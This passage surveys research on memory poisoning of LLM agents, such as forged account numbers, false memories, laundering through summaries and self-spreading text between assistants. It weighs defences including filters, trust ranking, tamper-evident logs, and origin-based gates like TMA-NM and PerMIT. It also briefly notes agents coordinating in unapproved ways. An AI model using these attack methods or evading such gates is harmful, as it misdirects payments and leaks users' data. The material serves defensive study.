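*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models and defences. It tests ten language models with three kinds of memory store on 1,227 hand-checked cases. Each case has a harmless history, a malicious addition and a later task. The agent does the task once without the addition and once with it, and its behaviour counts as corrupted if the second answer matches the attacker's target.

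Without the addition, the models answered correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. When there was no defence, the addition corrupted between 54.67% and 66.87% of answers. GPT-4o had the lowest corruption rate and GPT-5 the highest, so a newer model wasn't necessarily safer. Stores that keep passages intact were the most vulnerable, and stores that break them into separate facts were the least.

Entries that came from tools or other agents did more damage than entries from the user. This puts the bookkeeping service at greater risk, because its payments agent gets nearly all its input from the orchestrator and the shared store.

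Gao and colleagues also group the cases by how hard they are to defend against. In the easiest, a single entry is plainly harmful when it arrives. In the next, several entries look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. In the hardest, an entry has no effect until a particular kind of task comes up, such as the end-of-month report. Without a defence, the corruption rates were 45.37%, 51.73% and 76.72% respectively. Attacks that use several entries would probably succeed more often if the agent didn't have to retrieve them all at once.

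Earlier results on MINJA (Memory Injection Attack) had suggested that an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory almost at will. The attacker needs no access to the memory store and only asks the agent questions, worded so that the agent creates and saves a misleading record. That record then affects other users who share the memory. The original study claimed success rates of over 95% for getting such records saved and over 70%, on most datasets, for changing later answers.

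In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attack is meant to make the agent return one patient's data when a doctor asks about another. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

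The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the correct entries usually took the malicious entries' places in the context. Llama still accepted nearly all the malicious content but followed the pattern of the correct examples.

The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three. The attack's success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama. The store began with six entries and the attacker added up to four, so a search that returned ten may have excluded almost nothing.

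This experiment is small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the attack, but it shows that the original rates depend heavily on what the memory already contains. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack. That may be too optimistic, because the result also depends on how the agent searches. This agent compared texts character by character. The doctor's question contained only one patient's number, so entries that mentioned only that number looked more similar to it than malicious entries that mentioned two. A large store is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can word an entry like the later question.

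### Screening what enters the store

The obvious defence is to inspect each entry and reject the harmful ones. Gao and colleagues tested several such filters. One of them, Sunil and colleagues' memory sanitisation, gives each candidate entry a trust score, stores only those that score well, and filters them again at retrieval. The table shows the percentage of answers corrupted under some of the defences.

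| Defence | Single harmful entry | Several entries combined | Entry with a later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Several defences together | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Sanitisation removed about four-fifths of the corruption caused by single harmful entries, but only about two-fifths when the harm came from a combination of entries and half when it depended on a trigger. A filter that checks one entry at a time can't detect harm that arises only when entries are combined or when a later task triggers it. Combining defences worked best and hardly affected normal performance, but still left more than one answer in ten corrupted overall.

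When Sunil and colleagues tried sanitisation, the filter was too strict with one model and too permissive with another. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and judge, it rejected all 23 entries that reached it, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of which were malicious. Every accepted entry had the maximum trust score of 1.0, so filtering by trust again at retrieval would have removed none of them. The score measured how convincing the model found an entry, so a well-worded malicious entry could score highly.

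A screening system can also be good at catching instructions but useless against false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system made by the author's own company. Aegis screens each entry in four steps, using fixed rules first and then a language model. The best version caught 83.2% of a standard collection of hidden instructions.

Karunanidhi then added false memories to LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions from a long history of conversations. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that contained a wrong answer in ordinary language. One gave the user's number of playlists on a music service as 15, when the real number was 20. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored material. The agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, and the screening refused none of the false memories.

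A false statement can look exactly like a true one. To reject the entry about playlists, the filter would need to have the user's actual number of playlists, and in that case the agent wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi concludes that a filter that checks only the text generally cannot solve this problem, however good it is. The argument is persuasive and doesn't depend on the product.

The figure of 1.2% understates the attack's strength. The model that wrote the false memories had each question and its correct answer, and it wrote three false memories for every question in the test. A forger who knows that the bakery buys flour every month has some of this advantage, but few attackers could cover everything a customer might ask.

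The consistency check in *MemPoison* did better, perhaps because each case starts with some correct history that a new entry can contradict. A check of this kind could detect that the mill's account number has changed, but someone would have to ring the mill to find out whether it had really moved to another bank. For a new supplier, the check would have no earlier number to compare.

Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in Hermes, an agent framework that scans memory for suspicious patterns. The scanner matched none of the 89 files containing their malicious content. Attacks succeeded less often in Hermes than in the simpler framework they tested first, but they attribute this to the models, which refused more often when given a richer set of tools.

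### Ranking memories by source

If a filter can't recognise a false memory, the system can at least prefer memories from better sources. Aegis labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived. Something the user said counts as internal and has a trust value of 0.7, while text from a website, a tool or another agent counts as untrusted and has a value of 0. The harness then ranks entries by a weighted score. Leaving out some smaller terms, this is

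$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust}$$

By default, *w*<sub>s</sub> was 0.60 and *w*<sub>t</sub> was 0.15. Suppose the bakery's memory store contains both the mill's real account number, which the owner supplied, and the false one from the invoice. The false entry is worded much like the request to pay the flour bill, so its similarity is 0.82, while the real entry's is 0.50. These similarities are invented, but the gap of 0.32 is the one Karunanidhi measured.

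| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score with default weights | Score with *w*<sub>s</sub> = 0.45, *w*<sub>t</sub> = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real number, from the owner | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False number, from the invoice | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |

With the default weights, the false entry ranks above the real one. Trust adds 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 to the real entry's score, which offsets a similarity gap of only 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories led in similarity by nearly twice that amount.

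In the experiment, ranking by source with the default weights gave an accuracy of 0.317, compared with 0.300 without it. If the ranking had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80). The ranking moved the false memories out of first place for 13% of the questions, but the model read the top fifteen memories, and on average three of them were still false.

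With the larger trust weight in the last column, a trusted entry can overcome a similarity gap of 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475, a statistically significant improvement but still far below 0.850. The larger weight can also rank less relevant trusted entries above genuine untrusted messages. Suppose the mill does change banks and announces this by e-mail. The message closely matches the owner's request, with a similarity of 0.90, but it is untrusted, so its score is 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. An old remark by the owner about flour deliveries, with a similarity of only 0.40, scores 0.18 + 0.245 = 0.425 and ranks higher. A store with hundreds of entries will contain many such remarks, and together they can push the e-mail out of the context.

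Karunanidhi tested this by labelling the genuine evidence as untrusted and adding no false memories. With the higher trust weight, the agent retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042. This is an extreme case because real systems receive only some of their useful information from untrusted channels. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss would be proportional, so a service that gets a tenth of its evidence from such channels would lose about a tenth of its answers. The research agent gets most of its information from customers' mail.

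The results in *MemPoison* are mostly consistent with this. Ranking entries by the reliability of their source barely reduced corruption from single harmful entries (43.7%, against 45.4% with no defence) or from entries with a later trigger (71.8%, against 76.7%). But it cut corruption from combined entries from 51.7% to 17.0%, presumably because such an attack fails if any one of its entries drops out of the ranked results.

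Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering the scores of untrusted entries. The agent would still see the mill's e-mail, and false memories couldn't fill the context however closely they matched the request. Nobody had built or tested this when the study appeared. One false account number within the limit could still be enough to misdirect a payment, unless other rules restrict what an entry may authorise based on its source.

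### What attack success rate leaves out

Most studies of memory poisoning report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A low rate can mean that the agent resisted the attacks or that it has stopped being useful. The GPT-4o-mini filter that rejected every entry kept all malicious content out of memory, but the agent would have remembered nothing from one month to the next. When Karunanidhi labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted, there was no attack to count, but the agent could answer almost nothing.

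An attack can also do damage that the success rate doesn't measure. If false memories crowd out the real account number, the payments agent may refuse to pay anyone. The attack then counts as a failure because the forger gets no money, but the mill doesn't get paid. Karunanidhi therefore reports how much of the original accuracy survives, which was 35% with no defence.

Filters can do harm even when there is no attack. Karunanidhi tested several on harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". Two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of them, while the fixed rules in Aegis flagged 1.5%. A firm using either detector would lose many ordinary notes about passwords and security settings, a loss that its attack success rate does not measure.

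Xu and colleagues tested a simple defence, instructions telling the agent to treat its stored files with caution, and measured its effect on both attacks and ordinary tasks. With these instructions, the success rate of attacks through memory on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 22.2% to zero, but the model's score on users' ordinary tasks also fell, from 87.9% to 78.6%. For Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate rose from 52.8% to 72.2%, and the model did slightly worse on ordinary tasks.

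Models that resist attacks better don't always complete fewer tasks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed almost the same share of users' tasks under attack (65.2% and 66.0%), but the attacks succeeded in 55.6% of cases against Gemini and 11.2% against Qwen. Llama-3.3-70B had a fairly low attack success rate of 26.2%, but it completed only 48.3% of the tasks, so part of its apparent resistance may be a failure to complete tasks.

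## Controlling memory by its origin

Even if no filter can tell a false account number from a true one, the bookkeeping service can still limit how agents use the number. The forged invoice does little harm if agents may not use anything from an e-mail attachment to decide where money goes. To enforce this, the service has to record where each entry came from, preserve that record when agents rewrite the entry, and check it before an agent acts.

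### A log that reveals tampering

An intruder who can edit the store could simply change an entry or its recorded source. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, describe a safety layer called LoopHarness for agents that run unattended through many rounds of work. It keeps memory as a log that agents can add to but not edit, and gives each entry a tag:

$$h_j = \text{HMAC}_k(j \,\|\, e_j \,\|\, h_{j-1})$$

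Here *j* is the entry's position, *e*<sub>j</sub> its content, *h*<sub>j−1</sub> the previous entry's tag, and *k* a secret key that only the harness holds. HMAC is a standard keyed hash. It turns any text into a short tag that nobody can feasibly produce without the key.

Simple arithmetic can stand in for the hash. Each tag is the last two digits of 7 × (position + number in the entry + previous tag), where 7 is the secret key. Unlike a real key, this one could be worked out by anyone from a few tags. Suppose the bakery's log has three entries.

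| Position | Entry | Source | Calculation | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mill's account ends in 31 | Owner | 7 × (1 + 31 + 0) = 224 | 24 |
| 2 | The flour bill is due on the 5th | Owner | 7 × (2 + 5 + 24) = 217 | 17 |
| 3 | The mill's account now ends in 77 | Forged invoice | 7 × (3 + 77 + 17) = 679 | 79 |

If an intruder changes the 31 in the first entry to 77, the calculation gives 46, which no longer matches the stored tag. Replacing that tag with 46 would not help, because the second entry's tag would then have to be 71. Deleting the third entry is harder to detect, since the other two tags still match. LoopHarness therefore saves authenticated checkpoints that include the length of the log.

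All three tags are correct, including the one on the false account number. The harness computed that tag normally when the research agent saved the entry. The log is therefore proof that nobody has altered the entry since then, but not that the mill has changed banks. The AWS guidance *Secure agent memory and state* recommends an HMAC check on every memory read, but the forged number would pass that check too.

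### Trust that falls freely and rises only with a signature

LoopHarness also gives each entry a trust level. The system may lower this level automatically, but raising it requires a signed authorisation. If someone tries to raise it without one, the harness flags the attempt and stores the entry at the lower level. At the start of every session and round, the harness verifies the log again and checks for improper increases in trust, in case someone relabelled an entry directly on the disk.

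Detecting a bad label does not by itself keep the entry out of the agent's context, so a further rule lets only a limited number of recent, trusted entries back in.

Wu and colleagues tested these protections with 200 attacks aimed at memory. None succeeded against the full system, but 96% succeeded without the memory guard. The agents completed 96.9% of harmless target tasks with or without the guard. These attacks broke the rules that the guard enforces, so the result shows that the guard is necessary within LoopHarness. It is weaker evidence about attacks that obey those rules, such as a false number that the owner herself enters.

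### How a summary erases its source

At the end of a session, the research agent may summarize what it has read in a note: "The mill has changed banks. Use the account ending in 77." The note is a new entry written by the agent, and it doesn't mention the invoice. A rule against raising an entry's trust may not catch this, because the note has no earlier trust level to compare against. LoopHarness avoids this problem by keeping each round's summaries out of later contexts, but this also excludes any useful information in them.

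Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering. It can also happen when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text. If the research agent enters the false number in the firm's accounting program, a later search of that program returns the number from what looks like a reliable source. An attacker can also launder the number by sending several documents that all give it, so that it seems well confirmed.

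Some defences record which entries an agent used to write each note. The record helps only while it survives, and a paraphrase can break the link between a note and its sources. In Louck's tests, a defence of this kind stopped every direct attack but let through 47% of attacks that used laundering.

### Authority that survives rewriting

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, sets a memory entry's authority according to its origin when the harness first stores it. Content from the user or an authenticated tool may determine an action, and an agent's own notes may inform an answer. Outside content may not determine any consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending a message.

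Anything an agent derives from untrusted content remains untrusted, however the agent words it. If untrusted text goes into a tool, the harness also treats the tool's output as untrusted, without having to understand what the tool did. This is sometimes too strict, but it prevents the forged number from being trusted just because it came out of the accounting program.

When the payments agent proposes a transfer to the account ending in 77, the gate finds that the number came from untrusted memory. It then allows the payment only in one of two circumstances:

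- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, such as a supplier register and the mill's bank. Several copies of the invoice don't count.
- The owner authorises this payment. Her authorisation works once and covers a specific tool, account and amount, so nobody can substitute another account after she approves.

The gate guarantees that no untrusted entry causes a consequential action unless one of these conditions holds. The guarantee depends on the harness labelling every origin correctly, which Louck assumes it can do by authenticating the channel that content arrives through. To get past the gate, an attacker would have to forge an origin label, compromise two independent trusted sources, or take over the channel that carries the owner's approval.

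Louck compared the design with simplified versions of other defences on eight models. The table gives the results as percentages. "Confirmed actions" are legitimate actions with enough trusted support, and "unconfirmed actions" are legitimate ones that rest only on untrusted information.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundering attacks that succeed | Confirmed actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions allowed without asking |
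|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Recording derivation | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Controls within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The gate takes 1.3 microseconds per decision, while asking a language model to judge the content takes about two seconds. Louck also recreated four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and never in 1,152 attempts against TMA-NM. Without the rule about independent confirmation, the attack success rate stayed at zero, but the share of useful tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% because legitimate outside information could no longer lead to action.

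The zeros are less surprising than they look because the harness supplied each entry's origin in the main comparison, so the experiment tested whether the rule works with correct labels. Producing those labels in a real office may be the harder part. A deployed system must also determine which memory a value in a tool call came from. Louck's supporting experiments did this by comparing text, which could fail if an attacker disguised the value or an agent assembled an account number from fragments in its context. The comparison with single-session controls is also somewhat unfair, since the version tested treated stored memory as clean.

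Separate tests examined compromised trusted sources. One compromised source never got an attack through. Two independent compromised sources let 67% of attacks through, but requiring three sources blocked these. Two compromised sources from the same organisation also defeated a gate that only counted sources, but not one that checked whether they were independent.

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can explore their possible states. The program found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory entries and at most two sessions. A further machine check showed that no single step breaks the rule, but the argument that this holds for any number of entries and sessions is still partly done by hand. None of this protects against false statements in ordinary answers. The research agent may tell the owner that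 the mill's account ends in 77, and if she then types that number into a payment request, the system treats it as trusted.

### PerMIT: an agent that cannot read untrusted memory

TMA-NM lets an agent read untrusted memory but restricts its actions. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps untrusted memory out of the agent's context until someone approves the specific text. It uses two models, a protected agent that plans and calls tools but cannot read untrusted entries, and a quarantined reader that can search them. The reader has no tools, so it can't make a payment even if a malicious entry takes control of it.

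The protected agent receives only a handle, a reference such as "item 3" that reveals nothing about the content. It receives the same handle whether or not the reader finds anything, so an attacker can't use the success of a search as a signal. The agent works with memory through seven operations.

| Operation | Effect | What the protected agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves the agent's own note | Acknowledgement |
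| Recall | Fetches an entry | Its text if trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Asks the reader to find a value in untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Asks the reader for a summary, which remains untrusted | A handle |
| Display | Shows content to the user | Acknowledgement |
| Confirm | Requests approval of an exact value for one tool | The decision and, if approved, access to a readable copy |
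| Evict | Deletes an entry | Acknowledgement |

The agent can read its own notes, but it can never use them to authorise a sensitive action such as a payment. An account number therefore gains no extra authority when the agent writes it down. The forged supplier record would pass through the system as follows.

1. The agent searches the bakery's inbox. The harness stores the invoice as untrusted, and the agent receives only an acknowledgement.
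2. The agent asks for a summary of supplier details. The reader writes one containing the number 77, and the harness stores it as untrusted too.
3. A month later, the owner types "Pay the mill 840 euros". Her words are trusted.
4. The agent uses *fill* to request the mill's account number and receives a handle.
5. The agent calls the payment tool with the amount and the handle. The amount matches what the owner typed, so it passes. The handle triggers a confirmation.
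6. The owner sees the exact account number, her original instruction and a notice that the number came from an untrusted tool output. If she rejects it, no payment takes place.
7. If she approves it, the harness makes a confirmed copy for the payment tool and sends the money. The original remains untrusted.

The next month, the agent can reuse the confirmed number for payments without asking the owner. If the owner approved the false number by mistake, the agent pays the forger again.

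PerMIT gives two guarantees. Action Integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity concerns two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start alike and receive the same typed input and random choices, but may contain different untrusted memories:

$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Beh(\rho_1) = Beh(\rho_2)$$

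*DT* is the complete record of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and *Beh* is the protected agent's behaviour. If the displays and decisions are the same, the agent behaves the same way. A hidden entry can therefore influence the agent only through something in *DT*.

Jiang and colleagues used Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check both guarantees for the single-user core over runs of any length. The check does not establish that a deployed harness follows the model, or that the person or program at the gate decides well. The guarantees do not cover timing leaks or a compromised harness. The proofs for some features, including full support for batches of actions and shared memory, exist only on paper.

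Approval also applies to each value separately. Suppose the owner has confirmed her packaging supplier's account for payments and then types an instruction to pay the mill 840 euros. The agent could send the 840 euros to the packaging supplier without asking her again, because the account and the amount are each approved. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation covers the account and amount together, so it would prevent this.

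### What PerMIT's tests show

Jiang and colleagues used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a malicious e-mail enters an assistant's memory and may later cause the assistant to send private data to an attacker. They varied who or what made the decisions at PerMIT's gate. The table gives ranges across four models, in percent. The usefulness score combines seven abilities and drops sharply if any one fails.

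| System | Attacks that succeed | Usefulness | Harmless requests refused at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory search, no defence | 0–80 | 54–99 | – |
| PerMIT, approving everything | 0–10 | 86–96 | – |
| PerMIT, always deciding correctly | 0 | 86–96 | 0 |
| PerMIT, same model as verifier | 0 | 79–90 | 9–14 |
| PerMIT, small Qwen-3.5-2B verifier | 0 | 67–80 | 17–26 |
| PerMIT, small Qwen-3.5-4B verifier | 0 | 50–80 | 8–32 |

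Even a gate that approved everything let through at most 10% of attacks, so much of the protection must come from the separation between reader and agent and from the reader's own tendency to return clean text or refuse an attack. The zeros are weaker evidence of how well a language model would judge a forged invoice, because a plausible account number fits a request to pay the mill, while an unfamiliar address for private data looks suspicious beside an unrelated request. The experiment also did not let attackers repeatedly adjust their text to get past a particular verifier.

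The effect on usefulness varied between models. GPT-5.4 scored 99 with ordinary memory search and 79 when it checked its own requests under PerMIT, while Kimi-K2.5 rose from 54 to 89. PerMIT also searches memory differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. Jiang and colleagues counted gate decisions for three models, which averaged between 0.8 and 1.0 per harmless test. They did not measure how long people would take to make these decisions.

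### Recovering after a bad entry gets through

Suppose the mill calls to ask why nobody has paid for its flour, and the firm deletes the false entry. The number may still survive in summaries, search indexes and copies held by other agents. The firm must also delete PerMIT's confirmed copy, which is separate from the original. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents learned new skills from earlier skills. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

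Finding descendants requires a record of what each entry drew on. The LinEra system records every source that was visible when the agent wrote an entry, and encrypts entries so that deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. This can remove far more than the firm intended. According to Lin and colleagues, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. The score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. A firm that expects to remove bad entries should therefore have its agents write many short notes from the start, instead of a few long ones.

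Rollback restores the whole memory to an earlier snapshot and so does not require tracing every descendant. But it also discards good entries written since then, and it can bring back information that someone has asked the firm to delete. Lin and colleagues express the requirement as

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

*M*<sub>t</sub> is the current memory, *t*₀ is the time of the snapshot, and *L* is the part of memory that agents can use. *P*<sub>t</sub> applies current deletions and access rules to the snapshot. If the florist has left the service and asked it to erase her records, they must stay erased after a rollback to last month's snapshot.

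LoopHarness also exempts the counters that track risk when it rolls back memory, because otherwise an attacker could clear a suspicious history by forcing a restart. The survey also describes repair methods that trace which actions depended on the bad entry, keep whatever has independent support and redo only the affected steps. These methods improved immediate recovery and reduced the resources it required, but some faults returned later.

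Rollback doesn't reverse a bank transfer, and it can cause new errors if agents then act on outdated information. Suppose the payments agent correctly paid the electricity bill on the 5th, and the firm then restores a snapshot from the 4th. The restored memory has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. Before restarting, the firm should compare the restored memory with the bank's transaction records. A log of gate decisions, such as TMA-NM's, would help it identify payments that relied on the false number, which it could then ask the bank to recall. AWS also recommends keeping an unalterable version history for such investigations and having a way to quarantine affected entries across all the agents that may have received them.

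### When an honest source is wrong

The owner could mistype 31 as 13. TMA-NM would treat the number as trusted because it came from her, and PerMIT would accept it because it exactly matches what she typed. The requirement for two independent sources would not help, since it applies only to untrusted values. Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that trust in their system concerns where a value came from and what it may authorise, not whether it is correct. For large payments to a new account, the firm should check the numbers even when the owner supplied them.

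An agent can also record an honest person's uncertain claim as fact. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which agents sometimes stored a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. Editing the notes made agents rely on the claim less in later sessions. If the owner says "I think the mill may have moved to another bank", the agent should store her doubt along with the claim.

### Memory with several owners

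Louck's guarantee covers a single agent's memory, not memory shared between agents. The bookkeeping service would have to apply the same origin labels across all three agents. Otherwise, the research agent's untrusted entry might reach the payments agent as an ordinary message from another agent.

Sharing memory also requires deciding whose approval counts. In PerMIT's single-user version, the shift manager's confirmation does not authorise payments for the owner. In a shared version, once enough people have approved the same text for the same tool, others can use it without confirming it themselves. If someone objects, the entry cannot gain this exemption until a panel of later users has voted on it.

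Let *q* be the chance that an honest reviewer catches a harmful entry, *N* the number of approvals required, and *f* the number of fake identities an attacker controls. The panel has *k* seats, of which the attacker can occupy *f*<sub>s</sub>, and *m* votes clear an entry. In each attempt, the chance that a harmful entry becomes trusted is at most

$$(1-q)^{N-f} + \Pr[\text{at least } m-f_s \text{ of } k-f_s \text{ honest panel members accept}]$$

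Jiang and colleagues use *q* = 0.6, *N* = 10 and *f* = 2 as an illustration. All eight honest reviewers must then miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. With 31 panel seats, 20 votes needed and one seat held by the attacker, at least 19 of the 30 honest members must accept the entry, which adds about 0.83%. The total risk is roughly 0.9% per attempt, and requiring more approvals would barely lower it because most of it comes from the panel.

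The risk is higher if reviewers make the same mistakes, as they might if they all use the same model. In an experiment with up to 90 agents, none of 12 harmful entries gained trusted status, but 12 is a small number. The filter may also exclude useful knowledge. With 90 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtered shared memory raised the average score on telephone-support tasks from 0.65 to 0.80, while unfiltered memory raised it to 0.88. The two memories contained different entries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

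This approach does little for the bakery, where two people cannot supply ten approvals. The experiment's smallest group had 12 agents, which was also too few to produce the 20 votes needed to clear a disputed entry. A panel's decision also leaves earlier personal approvals in force, so someone who had already confirmed a false account number could keep using it.

Moving an entry from private to shared memory changes who may act on it, even if its content is harmless. Lin and colleagues describe a system in which the evidence for a skill carries over when another group adopts it, but the receiving group must decide separately whether its members may run it. For example, a bakery's procedure for paying suppliers may be sound even though the shift manager has no right to use it.

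### How many questions people can answer

These systems deal with uncertain information by asking someone, and they differ mainly in how often they ask. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has 40 customers who each pay ten suppliers once a month, and every account number came from an e-mail. If two independent sources are never available, TMA-NM requires 400 authorisations every month. PerMIT requires 400 approvals of account numbers in the first month and none afterwards, as long as the numbers stay the same and the system keeps the approved copies. However, an owner who approves a false number in January gets no further prompt that might make her notice it.

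Two independent sources would reduce the number of questions under TMA-NM, but nobody has measured how often two exist for routine payments. PerMIT's shared version may help larger groups. In a simulation with 120 users and 122 shared entries, it reduced required approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%. Automated verifiers can also answer some questions, but those tested refused 8% to 32% of harmless requests, and a person would have to handle many of those refusals.

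A confirmation also protects the bakery only if the owner can tell whether the account number is right. The screen shows her the number and its untrusted origin, but to check it she still has to ring the mill on a telephone number that didn't come from the invoice. She might do that for one unfamiliar account, but probably not for ten on a busy morning. The firm could request a telephone check only for new or changed accounts and large sums, where a mistake would cost the most.

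## How failures pass from one agent to another

Someone will eventually approve a false account number, and the damage will depend on how the agents are connected. In the example so far, the harm has come through one customer's memory. In a larger group, each agent that accepts the number can pass it to others. Some failures also spread without any false information.

### Routes between agents

Agents can affect one another by five routes, each of which the bookkeeping service might contain.

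| Route | How a failure could cross it |
|---|---|
| Message | The research agent reports the false number to the orchestrator |
| Shared memory | The research agent saves the number, and the payments agent retrieves it next month |
| File | The research agent puts the number in a supplier list that another firm's agent reads |
| Delegated authority | The research agent cannot move money, but it can ask the payments agent to do so |
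| Shared prompt | One model call decides for both agents, so the invoice's text can influence the choice of payment |

A firm can easily log messages between agents, but a shared prompt produces no such message, because the text and the decision it influences are part of the same model call.

Self-copying content includes an instruction to pass it on. If the forged invoice causes the research agent to repeat its text in every report, each report exposes another agent to the instruction. A filter that recognises the instruction can stop this. A cascading error can spread without an attacker or an instruction to copy it. For example, if the research agent misreads a 1 as a 7 in an account number and the orchestrator repeats it, the payments agent pays the wrong account. Only a check against another source would catch the mistake.

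An agent may also misuse another agent's authority. The research agent has no bank login, but if a malicious e-mail takes it over, it can ask the payments agent to send the money. Security engineers call an agent in the payments agent's position a confused deputy. To prevent this, the gate has to check whose authority a request relies on, not just which agent submits it.

Agents may also coordinate in ways nobody approved, by sharing information or dividing up work that each was supposed to do alone. Every message may be accurate, so a filter for false or malicious text would not flag them.

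### How quickly a failure spreads

Epidemiologists use a simple model for the early phase of an outbreak, and it applies to agents too. The number of new cases that each case causes is

$$R = c \times p$$

An affected agent passes the failure to an average of *R* = *cp* other agents, where *c* is the number of agents it contacts and *p* is the chance that each contact transmits the failure. If *c* is 10 and *p* is 0.15, then *R* is 1.5, and the number of new cases grows each round. One case leads on average to 1.5 new ones, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58.

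Now suppose a filter blocks 60% of transmissions. The chance falls to 0.06 and *R* to 0.6, so each round is smaller than the one before. The expected total, counting the first case, is

$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.6} = 2.5$$

With a filter that misses two in five harmful messages, the failure dies out after 2.5 cases on average. That filter would protect a single bakery poorly, but it is enough to end this outbreak, since blocking more than a third of transmissions brings *R* below 1. The agents already affected can still send money to a forger, though.

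If the ten contacts respond independently, about 37% of outbreaks with an *R* of 1.5 die out early by chance. A firm that tests a spreading failure once and sees it disappear therefore has little evidence that it won't spread next time.

The model omits much that matters in a real system. It assumes an endless supply of unaffected agents, but growth slows once most contacts already have the failure. It also gives every agent the same number of contacts, although an orchestrator may talk to all the others and spread a failure much faster than the average suggests. If all the agents run on the same underlying model, text that gets past one agent will probably get past the rest, so a filter may succeed or fail everywhere at once. A stored entry may take effect weeks later or affect a cleaned agent again. Agents may also change the content as they rewrite it, and they may find new contacts.

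Someone also has to be able to block the transmissions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The bookkeeping firm can put a filter between its own three agents but not inside the mill's agent, so if the failure reaches the mill, the firm depends on rules that both have accepted.

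### Text that copies itself through memory and files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines whether text can spread between assistants that can't message one another. It simulates 36 workplaces and households of 3 to 12 people, each of whom has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants read and write documents for their users, who then exchange those documents.

An attacker plants text in one document. The text spreads only if it survives in an assistant's memory, reappears in a later document written for an unrelated task, and enters the memory of the next assistant that reads it. In larger simulations using GPT-5.6 Luna, the text reached 60–80% of the assistants, and the longest chain had eight hand-offs.

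Those results depend on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored a clean copy of the text in each new document. When the assistants had to pass on the text without this service, they shortened and paraphrased it, so it deteriorated with each hand-off. A firm that lets its agents connect only to approved addresses would block this form of the attack without having to recognise the text. The researchers also tuned the text separately for each model until it survived a second hand-off in trial workplaces, so the results apply to a determined attacker rather than a stray malicious document.

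In the simulations, which give some idea of realistic contact rates, an assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. *R* exceeds 1 only if more than 83% of these contacts transmit the text at the lower rate, or more than 22% at the higher rate. The real thresholds would be somewhat higher, because files that an assistant sent before it was affected can't spread the text. Even so, an assistant that is fairly safe in a quiet office could be dangerous in a busy one.

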